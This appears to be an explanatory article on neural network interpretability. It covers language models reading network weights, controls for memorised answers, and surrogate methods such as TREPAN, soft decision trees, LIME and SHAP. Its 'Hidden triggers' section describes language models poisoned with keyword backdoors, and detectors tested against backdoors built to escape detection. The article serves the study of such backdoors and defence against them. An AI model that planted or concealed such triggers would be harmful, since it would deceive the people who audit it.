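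Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depend on how the weights are arranged.

The prompt also helped, as Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. It told Astra what each input channel represented, such as the player's piece, moving objects or obstacles. Each channel is a 10 × 10 grid, so every first-layer weight belongs to a known kind of object in a known place. Sean Goedecke, who argues that language models are not superhuman at reading weights, showed that a few lines of code turn this layer into a heatmap. The brightness of a cell is

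√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²),

where w₁ to w₃₂ are the weights that lead from that cell to the 32 units of the first layer. In the Breakout network's heatmap, a person can easily see the row along which the paddle moves. The pattern arises because a cell in which nothing ever appears receives no gradient during training, so its weights keep their small starting values.

Such a heatmap can't distinguish the example network from one that computes the other function that fits the table. In the example network, the weights from x₁ to the two hidden units are 1 and −1, which gives x₁ a brightness of √2, or 1.41, and x₂ has the same brightness. In the other network, all four first-layer weights are 1, so both inputs again have a brightness of 1.41. The heatmap correctly shows that both inputs matter in both networks, but not that one network uses their difference and the other their sum.

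Astra's answers had a similar gap when the Turing Institute researchers tested it on three games of their own. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the movements almost exactly, but it missed that the ship fires the bullets and called the game Frogger.

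Networks that language models write themselves are much easier to read. Astra wrote a Breakout network in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models translated it into Python from its weights and the rules of the game, without running the network, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. But Astra had designed this network as a set of rules before choosing the weights, and a trained network may not be reducible to a short program.

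### Controls for what the reader already knows

A reader of the example network's weights can work out that y = |x₁ − x₂|. Calling this "exclusive or" adds an interpretation, because the same weights could compare the temperatures of two rooms. To separate the structure in the weights from the meaning a reader adds, an experimenter can change the network and check whether the answer changes as it should. For the last row of the table, suppose the example network has a second output, 1 − y, and the two outputs are called "different" and "same".

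| Control | Effect on the example network | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights within a layer | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can become (1, −1) twice, so y = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Whether the answer depends on the arrangement of the weights |
| Reorder the hidden units | The function stays the same | Whether the answer depends on an arbitrary order |
| Use an untrained network | The weights are random | Whether the reader invents a task |
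| Reorder the outputs | "Same" comes before "different" | Whether the names come from the weights or from a remembered order |

Kundu used two of these controls in a replication with Claude Opus 5.5 and wrote the grading rules for each experiment before sending the first prompt. The networks played Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, so their first layers contained no map of the screen. Opus named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, with 5 out of 5 each for Pong and Freeway, 4 out of 5 for Breakout and none for Ms. Pac-Man.

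Opus's explanations show that it first picked out the bytes with unusually large weights, a choice that Kundu's own calculations confirmed. For Pong and Breakout, it then recalled from published lists what those bytes stand for, such as the position of the ball. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but recalled no list that matched them.

Across three experiments, Opus recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it does not just name a familiar task for any set of weights. Reordering the hidden units made little difference, with 6 correct answers out of 8, but Kundu considers this control almost trivial. In the example network, swapping h₁ and h₂ changes the weights leaving x₁ from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). The two values are the same, so a reader who looks for inputs with large weights will not notice the change.

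Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, used a stricter version on networks with tanh units. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. They reordered the units of two small networks and reversed the signs for half of them. Astra found the same relationships as before, with almost the same strengths.

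### Copying heads found, languages guessed

Kundu's clearest contrast comes from three small language models that predict text one character at a time, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters and one on English. Kundu removed the parts that connect the models' internal numbers to particular characters, then let Opus calculate with the weights in a Python session but not run the models.

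Opus had to find the copying heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "AB" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, a copying head makes "B" more likely. In all 15 attempts, Opus's answer included the head that Kundu had identified by running the model, though it often named extra heads too. To find it, Opus multiplied query weights by key weights and output weights by value weights, a method that Elhage and colleagues introduced and that the prompt had not mentioned.

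Opus answered "English" all 15 times it was asked which language the model had learned from. It was right only for the English model, so even its correct answers are no evidence that it could read the language from the weights. Opus estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the other two 26 to 38. This difference was a clue, since code uses many symbols, but Opus explained it away.

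Memory therefore helped with one question and misled with the other. Neel Nanda, whom the Turing Institute researchers cite, thinks that Astra is surprisingly good at old-style interpretability research and that nothing stranger is going on. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times, for *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, that the ability probably emerged because Astra had trained on earlier experiments by people. A remembered method, unlike a remembered answer, is useful on an unfamiliar network because its results still depend on the weights.

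Even the number of inputs and outputs a network has can suggest an answer. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks and gave every network 8 inputs and 4 outputs by adding unused ones, so that their shape would not reveal the task. This happened to be the shape of LunarLander, a well-known task, and Opus answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu tried again with 10 inputs and 5 outputs, which turned out to match another benchmark, and Opus named that one in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it identified the unused inputs and named the right task.

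Opus did better than Astra on sycophancy, choosing the right model in all six attempts from weights alone. Kundu also supplied the vocabulary and the embeddings, which let Opus calculate how strongly each head copies answer labels such as "A" or "B". A model that repeats the user's suggestion needs to copy such labels. But the experiment used only three pairs of models, so guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

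### A truck read as a horse

Ahmed tested Opus, without tools or class names, on small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Two of the networks had learned CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Opus recognised the dataset both times, based on real evidence in the weights. In each network, several hidden units have weights of one sign to outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the vehicles in the standard class order, and weights of the opposite sign to the six animal outputs.

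Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Only the numbering changed, and the network was as accurate as before. Opus identified the new positions of the vehicle group but still named the classes according to their usual order.

| Output | Actual class after the change | Class in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Aeroplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
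| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Opus interpreted nine pairs of related classes and got all nine wrong. For example, it mistook the link between automobile and truck for one between deer and horse. This control separates the two sources of an answer better than shuffling does, because shuffling destroys the structure along with the familiar order. A reader who had traced the weights from the pixels to the outputs could have recognised vehicles at any position among the outputs. Opus noticed that the outputs it took for cat and dog were oddly dissimilar, but it never considered that the order might have changed.

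Opus's arithmetic was often impressive. Given a network trained on handwritten Japanese characters, it worked out that the images were probably grey, although the prompt described them as colour. If the red, green and blue channels are identical, training changes their weights by the same amounts, so the differences between those weights can never grow beyond their starting values. The software draws each starting weight of a filter with 27 inputs from the range ±1/√27, or ±0.192, so two weights can start at most 0.385 apart. No pair in the trained network differed by more. This was good evidence but not proof, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed under the limit. Opus then inferred that the images showed sparse strokes on a dark background, and wrongly named MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

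The most striking error involved a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus identified it, with 70 per cent confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. Opus correctly found a feature for dark green that favours output 4, but labelled that output "frog" when it stands for trees. It also found that outputs 1 and 3, which stand for buildings and roads, are closely related, but interpreted them as cats and dogs.

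Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader. According to its own reply, Opus examined the first and last layers closely and only sampled the ones between. The results are therefore better evidence of where Opus got its class names than of what it could do with a calculator.

### Does access to the weights help?

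Matthew Honnibal criticised the original post for treating different abilities as one. By his count, only three of its experiments used raw weights alone, and every experiment on a language model allowed Python. Liu and Yang tested these conditions separately, using networks that predict whether simulated patients will die after a brain haemorrhage.

They planted relationships that could not be guessed from medical knowledge. In one, a made-up laboratory value l₃ added 0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0) to the log-odds of death. A value of 9 adds 2.7, which multiplies the odds by about 15. In another, the risk rose only if two laboratory values were both high. Astra had to describe the network with a simple formula, and it passed if the formula contained the relationship with the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network.

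| Weights in the network | What Astra had | Threshold found | Interaction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Weights, no tools | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | Weights, no tools | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3,457 | Weights, no tools | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3,457 | Weights and a calculator | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3,457 | Predictions and a calculator | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 38,401 | Weights and a calculator | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
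| 38,401 | Predictions and a calculator | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the calculator, a tool that runs Python code, Astra did equally well whether it could see the weights or only ask for the network's predictions. The calculator runs also used a more explicit instruction, but this does not explain the improvement, because with that instruction and no tools, Astra found only four of six relationships in the 3,457-weight networks.

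In a separate audit, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra found this group in all six runs, including three in which it didn't have the weights. A simple search program also found the group in under a second, though it put the age cutoff at 70. Liu and Yang had designed that search knowing what sort of group to look for.

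*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) lets language models calculate with a network's weights but not run the network. On ten reading tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74, so current models can extract a lot from small networks this way. But the benchmark does not compare these scores with what the same models could learn from the networks' predictions, which were enough for the clinical networks.

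### Hidden triggers

The clinical result should not carry over to every audit. Those networks have 20 inputs and change smoothly, so testing them on a modest number of well-chosen inputs reveals what they do. But a network with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, far too many to try.

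The Turing Institute researchers gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but not run any code. When the poisoned examples were included from the start of training, it identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When they came only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, and guessing would do at least that well about 17 per cent of the time. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model would do. In the first case, it relied on the unusual embeddings of some rare tokens. Astra took these tokens for the keyword, but they probably came from the gibberish.

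Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read weights. Its first task was to calculate the outputs of tiny transformers that had learned random links between tokens and classes, so it could not rely on remembering a well-known dataset. It reached 99 per cent accuracy on new networks, but only when ordinary code combined the individual calculations. When the model had to simulate a whole block of layers at once, its accuracy stayed at 45 per cent. A classifier that did not use the block's weights scored the same, which suggests that the language model was not using them either.

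Kabra and colleagues then trained a reader to answer questions about harmless faults, such as units that are never active, and tested it on backdoors, which it had not seen. For one common type, it gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93 per cent of the time. Across four types, including some designed to escape detection, the figure was 81 per cent. A hand-designed statistic did slightly better on the type it suited but did worse than chance on the faintest backdoors.

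These results are encouraging for networks of about 2,000 parameters, but the false alarms would be a problem in practice. At a setting that catches 94 per cent of the common backdoors, the reader also flags 20 per cent of clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had one of these backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Even with this training, many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation, and some answers may have come from the trained models' existing knowledge.

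### What people see in pictures of weights

People also bring expectations to pictures of weights. Someone who knows that a network classifies photographs may take the stripes in its first layer as a sign that it has learned the outlines of objects, although the random-label networks of Chowers and Weiss are evidence against this. Viewers can recognise a bright row in the Breakout heatmap as a paddle only if they know that the channel shows the player's piece. Such knowledge is often correct and useful, but it does not come from the weights, and a picture that agrees with it only weakly confirms it.

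The controls for language models would work for people too. Researchers could mix trained filters with shuffled and untrained ones, leave out the name of the dataset, and swap the labels between the pictures of two classes. If viewers see the picture for a 3 labelled "5" and describe the strokes of a 5, their description came from the label.

Comparing trained weights with shuffled ones can also expose misleading evidence. When Ahmed shuffled the weights of the CIFAR-10 network, Opus still cited large differences between some filters' colour channels as evidence of natural colour images. Such differences occurred in 3 of the 16 trained filters and 2 of the 16 shuffled ones.

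## How is a simpler model fitted to imitate a network?

Surrogate modelling usually relies only on a network's predictions. In Liu and Yang's tests, a language model with a calculator described clinical networks as well from their predictions as from their weights.

A global surrogate imitates the network over the whole range of inputs that interest the researcher. A local surrogate imitates it only near one input, usually to explain a single prediction. Vidal and Ferry write the general problem as

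minimise L(g, f) + λR(g) over all g in G,

where f is the network and G is a set of readable models. L measures how far g's outputs are from the network's, R is larger for more complicated models, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. The objective resembles the one for activation maximisation, but here the search is for a model and not for an input.

### From the network's outputs to a fitted model

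The researcher first chooses the inputs, which can be real data or artificial examples. This choice matters because the surrogate, a more readable model, is fitted only to the network's behaviour on these inputs. The researcher then runs the network on them, records its outputs and fits the surrogate to those outputs, ignoring the true labels. If the network mistakes a husky for a wolf, a good surrogate makes the same mistake.

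The last step is to measure fidelity, preferably on inputs that played no part in the fitting. For a classifier, the usual measure is the agreement rate:

agreement = (number of inputs on which g and f give the same class) / (number of inputs).

For numerical outputs, it is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − m)²,

where m is the network's average output. Suppose the network outputs 2, 4 and 6, and the surrogate gives 2, 5 and 6. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so R² is 0.875. A surrogate that always gave the average would score 0, and one that did even worse would have a negative score.

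A simple model fitted to a network's outputs can be quite different from one fitted to the labels. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula matched the network well, with an R² of 0.92. But it predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear formula fitted directly to them, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.78.

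### A line and a tree for the example network

The example network computes y = |x₁ − x₂|, and its outputs on the four rows of its table are 0, 1, 1 and 0. When x₁ is 0, the average output is 0.5, and when x₁ is 1, it is again 0.5. The best linear surrogate therefore gives x₁ a weight of 0, and the same goes for x₂. What remains is the constant 0.5. Its squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and so do the squared distances of the outputs from their average, so

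R² = 1 − 1/1 = 0.

Eshbaugh found the same effect in a trained network. The network had learned the curve x sin(x) between −4 and 4 almost perfectly, but the best straight line through its outputs had an R² of about −0.01. The curve has the same height at x and −x, so any slope that improves the fit on one side worsens it equally on the other.

A decision tree with two levels does much better on the example network:

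| | x₂ at most 0.5 | x₂ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at most 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The tree matches all four rows, so its agreement rate is 100 per cent and its R² is 1. But it gives 1 for both (3, 0) and (0.51, 0.49), where the network gives 3 and 0.02 respectively. Adding questions to the tree would reduce these errors but not remove them, because a tree with a fixed number at each leaf has only as many possible outputs as leaves, and the network can output any number from 0 upwards.

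### TREPAN grows a tree by querying the network

Algorithms that learn a decision tree from data run short of examples as the tree grows. In one dataset of 303 heart patients, four yes-or-no questions can divide the patients into 16 groups of about 19, and the algorithm must then choose the next question for each group using only those 19 or so patients. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik presented an algorithm called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They pointed out that a surrogate can avoid this shortage because the network can label as many new examples as the tree needs.

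TREPAN begins with a single leaf and the network's own labels for the training examples. At every stage it expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. Suppose 40 per cent of inputs arrive at one leaf, where the tree agrees with the network 95 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent arrive at another, where it agrees 70 per cent of the time. Their values are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the smaller leaf first.

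The algorithm needs at least 1,000 labelled examples to choose a question for that leaf. If fewer training examples reach the leaf, it generates the rest. It draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeping the values consistent with the answers that lead to the leaf, and has the network label the result. Because it draws each feature separately, some of these artificial patients may have a combination of age and symptoms that no real patient has.

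TREPAN then finds the single condition that best separates the network's classes and tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three symptoms are present". A tree limited to one symptom per question needs five questions to express that test. Each answer to the chosen test leads to a new leaf, where TREPAN queries the network about further examples. It stops splitting the leaf once it can estimate with reasonable confidence that at least 95 per cent of the examples there belong to one class. Otherwise it adds the leaf to the queue. Craven and Shavlik stopped every tree at 15 questions to keep it readable.

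They tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the true labels. Promoters are stretches of DNA where gene copying begins.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
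| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The sizes are averages over several runs. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions, but this slightly understates their size because an m-of-n test contains several conditions. TREPAN's tree had far fewer conditions than C4.5's only for protein-coding DNA (36 against 155), and it had about twice as many for promoters.

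The promoter result is also odd because the tree matched the correct answer more often than it matched the network's answer. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3 per cent of the examples. Because there were only two classes, one of them must have been right each time, and the accuracies imply that the tree was right and the network wrong in about 5.7 per cent of all examples. The network was wrong in 9.4 per cent, so the tree failed to reproduce about 60 per cent of the network's errors. Anyone using the tree to find those errors would have missed most of them.

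These networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units in one layer. TREPAN does not use the hidden units, so it can also be used on larger networks, but 15 questions may then be too few.

### Soft decision trees

Questions about single inputs suit medical records better than images, where one pixel says very little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every question depend on the whole image. Question i has a filter wᵢ, with one weight per pixel, and a bias bᵢ. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

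pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A larger β moves the probability of going right closer to 0 or 1. For the filter (1, −1), a bias of −0.5 and the input (1, 0), the total in the inner bracket is 0.5. The probability of going right is then 0.62 if β is 1 and 0.99 if β is 10. Every leaf has a fixed probability for each class, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

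Because these probabilities change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust all the questions together, whereas TREPAN settles each question before moving on to the next. The drawback is that a question can get stuck sending nearly everything the same way, where its gradient is almost zero. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty of

−½ log(α) − ½ log(1 − α)

for each question, where α is the share of inputs that go right. An even split costs 0.69 and a split of 99 to 1 costs 2.31. They made the penalty weaker further down the tree, where a question may have good reason to separate groups of unequal size.

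They trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The label of an untidy 3 contains only the digit, but the network might give a probability of 0.8 to 3 and 0.15 to 8, from which the tree can also learn that this 3 looks like an 8.

| Dataset | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Network |
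|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 (outcome of a game) | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter (measurements of printed letters) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation gave a better tree each time. On MNIST it closed about half the gap between the tree and the network, but the distilled tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On the letters, most of the gap remained.

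Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity because they wanted to use the tree in place of the network. Their accuracies still set a lower limit on fidelity. On MNIST, the tree is wrong for 3.24 per cent of the images and the network for 0.79 per cent, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 95.97 per cent. For the letters, the same calculation gives a lower limit of only 76.9 per cent.

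The MNIST tree has eight levels and 255 questions, but each image passes through only eight of them. A reader can view the filters for those eight questions as pictures, like the first-layer weights of a network. In a smaller, four-level tree, one question only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter responded to ink in the two places where closing the gaps of a 3 would make an 8. Averaging over all the leaves instead of using the most likely one makes the tree slightly more accurate, but explaining a single prediction then involves all 255 filters.

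### LIME fits a formula around one input

A surrogate that covers fewer inputs can be simpler, more faithful to the network's outputs, or both. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. In the example network, every input within a distance of 0.7 of (1, 0) has x₁ larger than x₂, so the local linear surrogate there is exactly x₁ − x₂, with an R² of 1. Near (0, 1) it is x₂ − x₁. The global surrogate averaged these two formulas into a constant.

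*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is designed to work with any classifier. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, which are words in a text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies, removing random words or turning random patches grey, and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally, it fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which parts are still present, giving more weight to copies close to the original.

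The explanation for an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)] over all g in G,

with

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

- f is the classifier, and f(z) is the probability it gives to the class in question for the altered copy z.
- g is a linear formula from the set G. Its input z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of x are present in z.
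- πₓ(z) is the weight of the copy. It is 1 for x itself and shrinks as the distance D grows, at a rate that depends on the width σ.
- Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. It is 0 if the formula uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more.

Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

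The example network's input (1, 1) gives a small case. Removing a part sets it to 0, and each possible copy is used once, with σ = 1.

| Copy z | Network's output | D² | Weight | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.07 |

The formula is 1.07 − 0.46z′₁ − 0.46z′₂. Its negative weights correctly indicate that removing either input would raise the output, but their size depends on the width σ. Both weights are −0.96 when σ is 0.5 and −0.12 when σ is 2. This dependence is one reason critics question LIME's stability.

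The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. For the input (1, 0), removing x₂ changes nothing because it is already 0, so the explanation includes only x₁, although raising x₂ would lower the output. In a text, LIME can measure the effect of words that are present but not of words that are missing. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no selection of image patches could explain its predictions.

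*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which fits the same kind of formula but replaces LIME's hand-picked weighting with one from game theory. Each part's coefficient is then its average effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added. For (1, 1), adding x₁ first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its coefficient is 0. SHAP's coefficients and constant always add up to the network's output, while LIME's formula is off by 0.14 here.

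Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers for which they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words. It also exposed a flaw in a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", from the message headers. The word occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

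In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The same students answered both times, with no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from a second look at the photographs, although the rise to 25 is hard to explain that way alone.

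The linear formula may be too simple for a complicated network. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces it with a soft decision tree. As the networks became more complex, the local R² of linear formulas and ordinary trees fell sharply, while that of soft trees stayed high. A soft tree takes longer to read than a list of weighted words, so some of the gain in fidelity comes from giving up simplicity.

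### The cost of the best surrogate and of an exact one

TREPAN chooses one question at a time, so it can miss a better combination of questions. In the example network, splitting the four rows by x₁ leaves a 0 and a 1 in each half, so the question seems useless, even though it solves the task when combined with a question about x₂. If the data also had 50 irrelevant inputs, a question about any of them would look just as good as the one about x₁.

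Finding the best tree would avoid this, but *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that constructing optimal trees has been known since 1976 to be NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Many cases are still manageable in practice. According to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have made general-purpose solvers for one important class of NP-complete problems a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Several studies found that optimal trees predict new data a few percentage points more accurately than trees built one question at a time. The same programs could produce optimal surrogates if researchers replaced the true labels with the network's outputs.

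An exact surrogate has to match the original on every input, not just on a sample. This is easy for the example network. The surrogate checks whether x₁ is larger than x₂ and outputs x₁ − x₂ if it is and x₂ − x₁ otherwise, which is correct everywhere, including at (3, 0). In a larger ReLU network, however, each combination of active and inactive units can have its own formula. With 40 hidden units there are about a trillion combinations, although many may never occur.

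Researchers have studied exact surrogates most closely for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents a method for finding the smallest single tree that gives the same output as the ensemble on every input. It also proves that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble that outputs "true" for some input only if the puzzle has a solution. If it has no solution, the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf marked "false". A fast method for finding the smallest tree would therefore also solve such puzzles quickly. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard, as Vidal and Ferry point out, whereas comparing two single trees is easy.

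The form of the surrogate also affects its size. Suppose the task is to tell whether an odd number of ten binary inputs are 1, which extends "exactly one of the two" to more inputs. A tree that tests one input at a time needs 1,024 leaves. A decision diagram, in which branches can rejoin, needs only 19 tests, because each level only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. Requiring exact agreement only where real data occur can also save effort.

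Access to the network's internals can also make the search easier. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning such a tree from data or queries. This guarantee applies only if, for each path down from the top of the tree, a weighted sum of the network's activations can indicate whether an input follows that path.

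## If a surrogate gives the same answers, does it explain the network?

A surrogate can copy a network's outputs without copying the steps that produce them. The rule "subtract the smaller input from the larger" gives the example network's output for every input, but the network calculates both differences and turns the negative one into 0, without checking which input is larger. This matters little to someone who only wants to predict the output, but much more to someone who wants to know why the network gave an answer or what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

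### Redundant if perfect, wrong if not

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if a surrogate always agreed with the network, people could use the surrogate and discard the network. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, Rudin argues, its explanation is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and people who can't tell which cases those are have no good reason to trust either model. Rudin therefore wants high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, to rely on models that people can read directly.

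A perfect surrogate makes the network redundant only if it covers every input. Near (1, 0), the formula x₁ − x₂ reproduces the example network exactly, but it can't replace the network because it fails at (0, 1). Even a surrogate good enough to replace a network may be that good only because it was trained on the network's outputs. Frosst and Hinton's distilled trees, for instance, were more accurate than trees trained only on the labels.

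An imperfect surrogate is less of a problem if its users know where it fails, and they can find out by running both models on the same cases. Suppose a decision tree disagrees with a network on 100 of 1,000 loan applications, and 80 of these disagreements occur in one leaf that receives 150 applications. In the rest of the tree, they disagree on only 20 of 850 applications, or 2.4 per cent. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares such post-hoc explanations to the simplified models that scientists use, which are useful as long as people know where they depart from reality. The paper does not say how to measure whether an explanation meets this condition.

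There is some evidence that approximate explanations help people. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they could see which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system. These explanations were highlighted images rather than surrogates, so the result supports approximate explanations only in general. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations led people to rely on a system too readily or worsened the joint performance of person and system.

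Rudin's alternative is most convincing where a readable model is just as accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, three rules based on age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data.

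Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decisions might require a model nobody can read, but she had not found one. But her examples mostly involve tables of meaningful measurements. On printed letters, Frosst and Hinton's best tree was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the networks, and there is no readable substitute for a large language model. For such systems, an imperfect explanation is the only kind available unless researchers can make parts of the network itself readable.

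### Fidelity on familiar inputs

A fidelity score applies only to inputs like those used to measure it. Suppose a researcher studies the example network on data in which x₁ is always larger than x₂. The hidden unit h₂ is then always 0, so a simplified network without it has perfect fidelity on these data. But for the input (0, 1), the simplified network outputs 0 and the original outputs 1.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same problem in trained transformers. They trained small two-layer models on 200,000 sequences of correctly matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An attention head does this by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one list for each position. The researchers simplified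 the head by keeping only the few directions in which these lists varied most on the training data.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model also failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. Anyone studying the simplified model would therefore have underestimated what the original could do.

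The errors suggest that the simplified head could tell whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but was less able to distinguish depths two levels apart. This was accurate enough for familiar patterns, but new ones required finer distinctions.

Another simplification made the head attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified model was faithful on new patterns, but on deeply nested sequences it was slightly more accurate than the original, which spread its attention too widely. This time, anyone relying on the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy. A surrogate that is faithful on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore may not be faithful on another.

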